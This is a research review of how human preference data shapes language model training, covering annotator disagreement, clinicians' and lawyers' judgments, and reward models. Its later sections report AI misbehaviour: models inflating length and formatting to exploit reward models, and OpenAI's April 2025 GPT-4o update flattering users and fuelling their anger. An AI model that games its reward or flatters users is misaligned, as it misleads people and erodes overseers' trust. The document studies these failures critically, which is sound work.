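The opposite problem, described earlier, is that a preference never shows because every reply reflects the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, gives the example of a user struggling with a loss, who might want either a reply that affirms their faith or a secular one.

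To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between four replies. One was an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3. The researchers had prepared the other three, usually one at each end of a scale of values and one balanced. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, another from economic and physical security to self-expression.

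Within every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their average positions were secular and towards self-expression, where only 41% of the people fell. Four ordinary samples from one model included a traditional reply for 15% of prompts, on average. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.

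Some of the greater spread among people is due to chance, because each person's position is an average over about 14 relevant prompts, while each model's is an average over all of them. But chance can't explain why the models are all in the same corner. Differences in the replies can't explain the spread among people either, because everyone in the survey chose from the same prepared replies.

### Disagreement over the same pair

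A direct way to hold the prompt and the replies fixed is to have several people judge the same pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two datasets built this way. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both replies in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores.

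They counted a pair as divergent if annotators favoured different replies, unless every preference was slight. This applied to 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the divergent pairs and sorted them by probable cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Probable cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
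| How long or detailed the reply should be | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the reply assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Claiming to be unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |

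Length has a positive weight in nearly every dataset, but it is also what people most often disagree about. For example, one MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply had 356 words and covered six considerations under separate headings, while the other had 53 words and left the choice to personal preference. Neither reply is wrong, and two sensible people could prefer different ones.

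Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The table only partly supports this. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and their agreement with each other about the causes was moderate (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). None of the categories covers an annotator who was tired or skimmed. If an annotator clicked at random on the necklace pair, a researcher looking for a cause would still notice the difference in length and might attribute the choice to it.

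Studies of annotators' consistency suggest that their judgments reflect both taste and carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses the PluriHarms dataset to measure how much a person's judgments vary within one theme. Most annotators were more consistent than chance. Inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators who could be removed to leave only clean data.

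People also disagree about stories for reasons that look like taste. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared pairs of stories, and their written comments show that they judged by different standards. One reader found a story more authentic because the character's actions revealed her mental state, while another valued empathy with a loss. All seven agreed, however, on a pair with a clear difference in quality. The researchers warn that when agreement is near chance, the majority vote depends heavily on who is in the sample.

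### What an average weight hides

Suppose 60% of people like lists and choose the reply with a list 75% of the time, while the other 40% like prose and choose the list 25% of the time. Lists win 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of the votes, or odds of 1.22 to 1. A regression on these votes would estimate that lists raise the odds of winning by 22%, which suggests a mild preference for lists that nobody in this population has.

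A second population in which everyone chooses the list 55% of the time would produce the same weight. Having two people judge the same pair wouldn't tell the populations apart either.

| | Everyone mildly likes lists | 60% like lists, 40% like prose |
|---|---|---|
| Lists win | 55% | 55% |
| Two people agree on the same pair | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| One person makes the same choice on two similar pairs | 50.5% | 62.5% |

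Only repeated choices by the same person can show whether disagreement between annotators comes from taste or carelessness. The agreement rates in MultiPref can't separate the two by themselves. Doing so requires a dataset that records who cast each vote, which Compar:IA's doesn't.

The average also depends on who votes. If the proportions were reversed, so that 60% liked prose, lists would win 45% of the time and their weight would turn negative, even though no individual's preference had changed. When a factor helps on one site and hurts on another, the sites may therefore have different mixes of the same kinds of people.

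Community Alignment does identify its annotators, so Movva and colleagues could give each annotator $a$ a separate weight for a feature. They assumed that these weights follow a normal distribution:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

The average is $\beta_j$, and $\tau_j$ measures how much people differ. Together they determine the share of annotators whose preference is opposite to the average. Movva and colleagues report this share for prose (18%), and the same calculation gives the other shares.

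| Feature of the reply | Average weight | Spread between people | Opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Practical suggestions, not ethical or social critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Focuses on emotions and well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% |

People differ most, by a wide margin, over prose and lists. Hardly anyone has a strong preference about the feature in the last row, which looks like an even split but has a very small spread. For the five features with the largest spread, the average clearly favors one side, so these annotators mostly differ in how strongly they hold that preference, though a minority prefer the opposite. None of the five resembles the invented example, where strong opposing preferences nearly cancel.

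The weight of prose varied with age, gender and education, and the weight of sustainability varied with country and politics. These tests show that groups differ, but not by how much. Some of the variation between individuals may also come from their prompts, because an annotator who mostly asks for travel itineraries has more reason to want lists than one who asks about grief.

Learning an annotator's taste for lists from up to 16 of their conversations only slightly improved predictions of their other choices, raising the model's AUC by up to 1.1%. AUC measures how well a model's scores separate wins from losses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers personalised only this feature, partly because adapting to someone's politics risks creating an echo chamber.

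### Models fitted to individual people

In a larger experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer a model fitted to their own past choices. It brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after they had first rated replies. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the second was the same model trained on the ratings of all PRISM participants together. The third, a personalised version, also learned ten tokens specific to each participant, which it read before the prompt. The fourth got a written description of the participant, based on demographics or on a summary of past conversations.

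| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with unmodified model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's ratings. Personalisation added about 1.5 points to the rating and raised the odds of being chosen first by 12%, equivalent to winning 52.8% of direct comparisons with the unpersonalised model. The difference in first choices was borderline statistically significant.

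This could mean that people's preferences are largely shared, but the experiment had little information about each person. PRISM contains about 46 ratings per person, and the models were told to keep replies under 50 words. Participants therefore had little chance to show whether they like long replies, and *Diverging Preferences* found the most disagreement over length. Personalisation might have looked more useful on a dataset with more varied replies.

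People are also inconsistent, which limits what any model can learn about them. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, they ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time. Their general wishes changed less. When shown the description of a good AI system they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

Length explains part of the result. First replies averaged 355 characters for the two trained models, 306 for the unmodified model and 262 for the one with a written description. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen first by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant lead over the unmodified one, while the pooled model's lead shrank more.

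They also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. At equal length, an extra point for specific, tailored content was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for behaving like a friend. Training had increased all three traits. The researchers worry that sycophancy and simulated friendship please people in a short experiment but may harm them over time.

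Average preferences were much easier to reproduce than individual choices. When GPT-4o played each participant from a written profile and ranked the participants' own conversations, it reproduced the models' overall popularity almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). But it picked the participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Which comparisons separate the three sources

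Whether a difference in weights comes from the task, the people or the outputs depends on what a comparison holds fixed.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Possible sources of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit against HH-RLHF | Almost nothing | Task, people, instructions or outputs |
| PRISM against Community Alignment | Instruction to discuss values | Outputs or people, and the prompts they wrote |
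| Coding against writing on Compar:IA | The site and its voting rules | Mostly the task, but voters and outputs may differ too |
| The five-country survey | Prompts and replies | People |
| Several annotators on one MultiPref pair | Prompt and replies | People, including their carelessness |
| Individual weights in Community Alignment | How the replies were made | People, and perhaps the prompts they wrote |

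The evidence that people differ is therefore the cleanest. The outputs annotators choose between clearly limit what a dataset can measure, as the missing traditional replies show, but nobody has measured how much changing those outputs changes a given weight when the annotators and prompts stay the same.

The effect of the task is the hardest to isolate. The weight of formatting varied between requests on Compar:IA, and length counted for more in news summaries than in summaries of Reddit posts, but neither comparison had the same people judge both kinds of text under the same instructions. *PRISM-X* comes closer, because the same participants used the same four models for open conversation, personal values, controversial topics and emotional well-being. The trained models' lead didn't differ reliably between these subjects. However, all four are conversations, and a fair test would have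 the same people also judge code, translations and summaries.

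## Stated criteria and revealed preferences

Companies that pay annotators usually tell them what to look for in an answer. These stated criteria can differ from revealed preferences, which researchers estimate from the answers annotators choose. An annotator told to put accuracy first might still pick the better-formatted answer over the more accurate one.

### What developers ask for

Stiennon and colleagues ranked their six criteria for Reddit summaries by importance but didn't specify how much weight each should get. They wrote in the instructions that there were no "hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions" and that labellers would learn to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback. For some training comparisons, the feedback showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why, so labellers were also learning the researchers' preferences.

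The instructions for scoring single summaries from 1 to 7 were more precise. A summary got a 4 for accuracy if it made a substantial statement that the post didn't support, and at most a 5 if it included even a trivial unsupported detail. It got a 4 for coverage if it left out an important piece of information. Labellers still had to decide for themselves how these scores should affect the overall score.

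*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) defines coverage more strictly in its instructions for book summaries. Everything in the summary should be important, and the summary should omit nothing more important than what it includes. By that definition, a padded summary has poor coverage even if it mentions every key event.

When the criteria conflicted, OpenAI told the labellers producing InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user first, but told those evaluating the finished models to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

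Wang and colleagues gave the HelpSteer3 annotators a longer set of rules. Overall helpfulness comes first, followed by correctness and completeness, clarity, length and complexity of language. When judging correctness, annotators should check whether an answer follows the prompt's instructions before they consider its factual accuracy.

Under the guidelines, annotators should also weigh errors instead of counting them. Suppose a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong, while the other gets both right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first answer despite its two errors, because the user wanted to know the winner.

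| | OpenAI, Reddit summaries (2020) | HelpSteer3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Third of six criteria | Second of five, after overall helpfulness |
| Length | Concision is fifth of six | Usually irrelevant, but the shorter answer wins a tie |
| Formatting | Not on the list | Counts towards clarity |
| Grammar | Matters less than being understandable | Small errors only break ties |

If HelpSteer3 data gives headings a positive weight, the annotators may just be following their guidelines. Chatbot Arena visitors have no such guidelines, so the same weight there would reflect their own standards.

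### Two ways to look for a gap

Reading the reasons annotators give is one way to check whether they follow their instructions. Wang and colleagues searched the HelpSteer3 justifications for keywords and found that 49.4% mentioned correctness, 49.5% mentioned coherence and 31.2% mentioned length or detail. For science and technology prompts, the share mentioning correctness was 62.4%.

The 31.2% seems high given the rule that length should rarely count, but the keywords include "detailed", "comprehensive" and "thorough", which annotators may well use to praise a complete answer. The shares also depend on how much people write. Justifications in the earlier HelpSteer2 data were more than twice as long, and 46.5% of them mentioned length or detail and 67.7% mentioned correctness, though those annotators didn't necessarily care more about either. Wu's swapped replies also showed that people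 can give convincing reasons for choices they never made.

The other way is to have the same person score each answer on the criteria and choose between them. A regression can then estimate how much each criterion contributes to the choice. Most of these regressions assume the criteria add up, so an extra point for accuracy is worth the same whatever the other scores are.

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) proves that this assumption can reverse the apparent importance of two criteria. For example, suppose an annotator scores answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and clarity, and her overall score is always the lower of the two. If every answer in the dataset scores 4 or 5 for accuracy and 1 to 4 for clarity, her overall score always equals the clarity score. The regression then gives accuracy a weight of zero, even though she would give an inaccurate answer a very low score.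 In a dataset of clear but inaccurate answers, the same annotator would seem to care only about accuracy.

Kitch and Shah cite a study in which half of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules when deciding who should get priority for a kidney. Their own data come from hotel ratings and reviews of research papers, so we don't know how common such rules are among people comparing chatbot answers.

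### Clinicians who chose and also scored

Elhassan and colleagues analysed 26,804 choices between answers from 13 models. At least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries made the choices and also scored the answers. The 9,236 prompts covered 76 specialties and ranged from short questions to detailed descriptions of patients.

For each criterion $k$, such as harmlessness, the researchers subtracted the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one:

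$$\Delta_k = s_k(\text{chosen}) - s_k(\text{rejected})$$

The *safety contradiction rate* is the share of choices in which $\Delta_k$ is negative, meaning the clinician chose the answer she had scored lower. The *safety non-informativeness rate* is the share in which $\Delta_k$ is negative or zero. The researchers could calculate these rates only for the 5,168 choices with complete data, about a fifth of the total. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

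| Criterion | Contradiction rate | Non-informativeness rate | Both answers scored equally | Higher-scored answer chosen, when scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% | 41.3% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 96% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the second column and conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. In 19.8% of choices, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of these criteria. But most of the "non-informative" choices are ties. A clinician who thinks two answers are equally safe has to decide on some other basis, and can reasonably choose the clearer one. When clinicians scored the answers differently for accuracy, they almost always chose the more accurate one.

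The researchers also tested how well three groups of features predicted the choices. Accuracy and harmlessness formed the safety group. The behaviour group recorded whether an answer refused or told the user to seek further care, and the surface group consisted of length and the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness. They measured each group's success with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell(\hat\beta)}{\ell_0}$$

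Here $\ell(\hat\beta)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to all the recorded choices, and $\ell_0$ is the same quantity for coin flips. The result is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if they predict every choice with certainty. The last column converts it to the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the answer the clinician chose, because the result itself isn't a percentage of choices.

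| Features | Pseudo-$R^2$ | Share of the three groups' total | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: accuracy, harmlessness | 0.551 | 48.3% | 73% |
| Behaviour: refusal, referral | 0.0002 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Surface: length, clarity, completeness | 0.588 | 51.6% | 75% |
| All together | 0.731 | – | 83% |

The study's claim that surface features outweigh safety rests on a small difference, 0.588 for surface features against 0.551 for safety. "Surface" is also a doubtful name for a group that includes completeness, since an answer about chest pain that leaves out a warning sign could kill the patient. Length is the only feature in the group that clearly concerns presentation, and the researchers don't report how well it predicts choices by itself.

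The shares also don't show how much the groups overlap. The separate pseudo-$R^2$ values for safety and surface add up to 1.139, but the two groups together with behaviour reach only 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the pseudo-$R^2$ by 0.180, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by 0.143. More than half of the total could therefore belong to either group. Answers that clinicians rated as accurate also tended to get high scores for clarity or completeness.

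Across the prompt-length groups, only 1.5–1.6% of answers were refusals and 1.1–1.4% referred the user elsewhere, so few pairs can have differed in either respect. The near-zero figure for behaviour therefore doesn't show that clinicians are indifferent to refusals.

### Why a preferred model can still be unsafe

The clinicians' most preferred model received failing harmlessness scores in 18.0% of its ratings, which seems hard to reconcile with a contradiction rate of 4.0%. Part of the explanation is that clinicians can prefer an answer to the alternative without judging it safe in absolute terms. If both answers to a difficult case are dangerous, the less dangerous one wins, and its model moves up the ranking despite receiving another failing score.

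The models were also given different cases. Only models that can process images received electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and 89.9% of responses in that category failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 3.6% in reproductive health. A model's failure rate therefore depends heavily on which cases it received. Contradiction rates don't have this problem, because the same clinician scored both answers to the same case.

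Across the 12 models with published scores, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, so a model's preference rank barely predicts its failure rate. (One of the study's charts shows −0.61, which doesn't match the published scores.) This makes the ranking unsuitable for choosing a safe model, but because the cases are so different, the lack of a relationship can't show that clinicians ignored harm.

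Elhassan and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. If a clinician chose one answer but gave the other a higher score for accuracy or harmlessness, they reverse the choice before calculating the ranking. This would affect at most about 6% of the choices with complete data, yet it noticeably changed the order of the models. Reversing choices can't correct for the different cases, and it does nothing when both answers are unsafe. A minimum safety score for every model would deal with unsafe answers more directly.

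### Lawyers' choices and rubric scores

The clinicians' study uses scores as the standard for finding faults in choices. *JudgmentBench* tests both scores and choices against the quality level at which Claude was told to write each legal document. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a collection by the legal AI company Harvey, along with the rubrics that legal experts had written for them. The rubrics award points for specific elements of structure, style and substance, and deduct them for faults such as invented facts.

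Each lawyer alternated between comparing three documents in pairs on one task and scoring three documents with the rubric on the next. This produced 1,530 choices and 1,539 rubric scores. Because no lawyer used both methods on the same task, the study can't show whether an individual lawyer's choices contradicted her own rubric scores.

| | Choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Intended better document came out ahead (ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
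| Correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The lawyers' choices matched the intended order more often by 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). The difference looks far larger in the second row because pooling cancels individual mistakes, though not biases that the lawyers share. Each pair of quality levels on a task received about 17 choices. If every lawyer were independently right 67% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time.

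Such a bias could explain much of the result, because the better document was nearly always longer. In the length-inversion test described earlier, Yang and colleagues estimated that the excellent documents would win 57.0% of the time at equal length, close to the rubric's 54.2%. However, the two figures come from different pairs and different people. Nobody has repeated the rubric scoring with length held constant, so the rubric's true disadvantage is unknown.

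The rubrics also weren't written to measure the qualities the researchers varied, such as analytical depth. A shallow memo and a subtle one, for example, get the same point for mentioning a filing deadline. About three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion ended in ties. One task had only two criteria, and another had 26.

### Four explanations for a gap

Suppose annotators prefer answer A although the rubric gives answer B a higher score. The annotators may have missed an error in A, or their first impression may have affected everything they noticed afterwards, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. Alternatively, the rubric may leave out something valuable in A or give the wrong weight to what it includes. These explanations lead to different predictions.

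| Explanation | What researchers should find | What should close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | Annotators' choices match their own accuracy scores but not a careful check by someone else | Pointing out the errors before people choose |
| Halo effect | One person's scores rise and fall together, even on unrelated criteria | Nothing simple, since one person's scores and choice may already agree too well |
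| Missing criterion | Annotators agree on a winner when the rubric scores are equal | Adding the criterion |
| Wrong weights | The criterion scores can predict the choices, but the rubric's total can't | Changing the weights without new scores |

Missed errors don't easily show up in the clinicians' contradiction rates. A clinician who overlooks a wrong dose will probably choose that answer and also score it highly for accuracy, so her score and her choice agree. The clinicians could therefore have missed many more errors than the 2.1% contradiction rate suggests. Hosking and colleagues found such errors only because they checked the outputs themselves, and the gap between their checks and the annotators' ratings was widest for assertive text.

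A halo effect would also make contradictions rarer. If a clinician likes an answer's layout and raises all its scores a little, her accuracy score will predict her choice even though she never weighed accuracy. Two findings fit this explanation: accuracy and harmlessness overlapped heavily with clarity, completeness and length as predictors of choice, and clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about broader qualities such as fairness. But inaccurate answers may really be worse in other ways, and clinicians may disagree about accuracy because guidelines differ between countries.

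An experiment could separate these possibilities by adding formatting to an answer without changing any facts. If its accuracy scores rose, that would be a halo effect. Another option is to have one group of clinicians check the facts and a different group choose between the answers. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study reported more factual errors in outputs simply because the text answered the wrong prompt, which suggests that the halo effect exists at least in that group.

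*JudgmentBench* provides some evidence that rubrics omit a criterion lawyers use. The rubrics often failed to distinguish between documents when lawyers clearly preferred one. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise persuasive force and strategic judgment without being able to list them in advance. They may be right, but a shared preference for longer documents would produce the same pattern. If unwritten expertise were the cause, the gap between choices and rubric scores should also be largest among the most senior lawyers, but it was smallest among them.

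Changing the weights could improve the legal rubrics only to a limited extent, because no weights can separate two documents that tie on every criterion. Removing all the penalties, which is one way of changing the weights, made little difference to how well the lawyers' rubric scores matched the intended order. This suggests that the problem in these rubrics is more likely a missing criterion than wrong weights.

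Peer reviewers differ in how they combine the same criteria. Kitch and Shah analysed reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference where reviewers score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution before giving an overall rating. The contribution score was by far the best predictor of the overall rating. For each review, the researchers estimated the overall rating that the whole community would typically give with the same criterion scores, and compared it with the reviewer's actual rating. Under a simplified model of how the conference accepts papers, removing these differences would change nearly 16% of decisions. If annotators of chatbot answers differ as much, no single set of rubric weights will reproduce all their choices.

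### What changes when annotators know who is asking

Annotators may also depart from the stated criteria because applying the criteria takes facts they don't have. The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, depends on whether the asker has high blood pressure. An annotator who doesn't know what the asker needs has to guess or apply their own taste. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang et al., 2024) sampled 3,580 questions from five datasets used to test language models, and GPT-4o classified 76% as open-ended and 19% as subjective.

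The researchers had language models write follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". They then compared three arrangements. In the first, neither the models nor the annotators saw this context. In the second, only the annotators saw it. In the third, both did. Three people judged each of 100 questions for each pair of models in each arrangement. The table shows each model's win rate among questions with a majority verdict, and the remainder are ties.

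| Models compared | No context | Context for annotators only | Context for annotators and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.2% / 48.8% | 40.9% / 50.5% | 52.8% / 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 58.8% / 37.5% | 45.9% / 36.5% | 55.6% / 24.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 38.8% / 54.1% | 36.7% / 50.0% | 49.4% / 34.5% |

Malaviya and colleagues report that context can reverse rankings. For human annotators, this happened only in the last column, where the models had written new answers. GPT-4o seems to have adapted its answers to the person asking better than Gemini did, so annotators were judging different answers. When only the annotators received context, the winner didn't change in any pair. Claude's lead fell from 21 points to 9 and ties became more common, but with fewer than 100 questions per comparison, chance could explain a good part of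 that.

Agreement between the human annotators rose by about 3 to 9 points with context, but only the largest of the six increases was statistically significant. The measure also makes agreement look high, because a question scores 67% when two of three people agree. Three people choosing at random would score 75% if they never chose a tie, and 63% if they chose ties as often as either answer. The rates of 66–71% without context are therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, and the rates of 71–76% with context aren't much better.

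Context also changed the reasons people gave. The share of reasons about style, tone, length or similar features fell by 5 to 7 points, while relevance and correctness came up more often. However, annotators who saw the context had to first record whether each answer met each of the asker's needs. That checklist may have directed their attention to content regardless of the context. A fairer test would give a third group the context without the checklist.

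### Should choices define what is good?

A gap between choices and stated criteria could count against either one, but some philosophers and AI researchers argue that choices shouldn't be the final standard at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. It proposes that an AI system should meet norms suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. A medical assistant would then have to meet the norms of good medical advice, even if raters preferred a more reassuring answer.

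As the clinicians' study illustrates, votes on which answer is better cannot establish whether an answer is safe enough to give a patient, no matter how many votes are collected.

Defenders of preference data can reply that someone still has to judge whether an answer meets a norm. Written rubrics are one way to attempt this, but those in *JudgmentBench* mostly failed to distinguish documents of different intended quality. If experts know more than they can write down, their choices contain information that a list of norms would omit. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the lawyers' preference remains after controlling for length.

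Another reply is that many choices already express judgments about norms. HelpSteer3's annotators had instructions to put correctness before clarity and mostly to disregard length, so their choices reflect those rules more than what they enjoyed reading. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, by contrast, may vote by any standard they like.

The argument for treating choices as final is strongest when the choice affects only the person making it. If someone asks for a poem and prefers the more sentimental of two, no expert has grounds to correct her. The argument is weakest when the chooser can't check the answer or when someone else bears the consequences, as when a clinician chooses advice for a patient. Agreeing on norms for those cases won't be easy, because even the ICLR reviewers, who worked in the same field with the same three criteria, combined them differently.

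## What reward models and model judges learn from human preferences

Developers train reward models on annotators' choices, whether those choices follow a norm or a habit, and then train language models to score highly on the reward models. The second step can turn a slight human preference into a very strong tendency in the language model.

Training adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\text{average of } R(x,y)\;-\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

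$R$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has drifted from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for drifting. If training reached the best possible result, it would multiply the starting model's odds of writing answer A rather than answer B by $e^{(R_A-R_B)/\lambda}$. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a voter prefers A to B are $e^{R_A-R_B}$, so training would multiply the starting model's odds by the voters' odds raised to the power of $1/\lambda$.

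Suppose bold type raises an answer's odds of winning by 11%, enough to win 52.6% of otherwise even votes, and the starting model uses it in 30% of its answers. If $\lambda$ is 0.04, a value researchers have used, the power $1/\lambda$ is 25, and $1.11^{25}$ is about 13.6. Multiplying the odds that an answer contains bold type by 13.6 raises them from 0.43 to 5.8, so the share of answers with bold type goes from 30% to 85%. Real training stops short of this optimum and other features also affect the score, so the 85% only illustrates how strong the effect can be.

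Training also favours the traits that are easiest to change, because it can only reinforce answers that the model samples. Nearly every batch contains some longer answers and some with more bold type. If the model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch will hardly ever contain a correct solution to reinforce, and a reward model that can't distinguish that solution from a wrong one won't score it higher.

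### Length in 2023 and 2025

The classic demonstration of length's influence is *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions. Stack pairs answers from technical question-and-answer sites and uses votes to decide which is preferred. RLCD contains no human choices. A model wrote both replies in each pair, one under instructions meant to produce a good answer and the other a bad one.

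| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the rise in score not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
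| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, people slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length, and answers more than doubled in length during training. Most of the improvement in score came from this added length, since scores hardly rose between answers in the same 20-token length band before and after training. Answers on Stack were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from making them longer.

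In the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. The resulting models did about as well as those that had learned from preferences. OpenAI models chose the winners and may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting model, the answers were longer than those produced after training on length alone (141 tokens compared with 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suspect that training on length, combined with the penalty for drifting, made answers more descriptive.

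The reward model relied so heavily on length because it learned little else. On new WebGPT pairs, it picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, not far above the 55.7% achieved by always picking the longer one. It gave nearly equal scores to the two answers in most training pairs. Where it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, even when people had chosen the shorter one.

Answers still grew longer in a later test with different methods. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, trained a model on 10,000 comparisons, then ran four rounds in which it answered new prompts and learned from whichever of its answers scored higher. Its answers averaged 901 characters at the start and 1,409 after training on the comparisons. After the four rounds, they averaged 1,709 when a separate reward model did the scoring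 and 2,412 when the model scored its own answers. GPT-4 had picked the preferred answers in the original comparisons, so this shows training amplifying a model judge's preferences rather than people's.

### How little biased data it takes

Reward models can pick up a preference for formatting in the same way, from very few examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took a set of answer pairs judged by GPT-4, removed every pair containing bold type or lists, and added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one won. The table shows how often the resulting reward model preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

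| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to at most about 500 pairs. The experiment strongly favoured the bias, because the added pairs differed only in formatting, formatted text lost in none of the remaining pairs, and the test pairs came from the same editing procedure. In ordinary votes, bold type sometimes loses and usually comes with other differences, so 500 ordinary votes would have a weaker effect. But a developer who adds a small batch of unusually uniform data could accidentally get a similar result. The same sensitivity helps explain why reversing 1,000 Arena votes was enough to change a reward model's behaviour on safety questions.

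Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to train language models. Even the reward model that had seen no formatted pairs made the language model use more bold type and lists. The effect was stronger when the language model kept writing new answers to be scored than when it learned from one fixed batch, because each round produced answers that exploited the reward model's weakness a little further. Repeated scoring produced about as much bias toward formatting after 20,000 prompts as the fixed batch did after 60,000.

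### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update combined several changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, as the choices in HH-RLHF did, so adding it probably made the flattery worse. OpenAI's first statement, in a copy posted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

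User preferences also affected the decision to release the update. The standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data. A second measure of user approval is a poor way to detect a fault that user approval helped to cause. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

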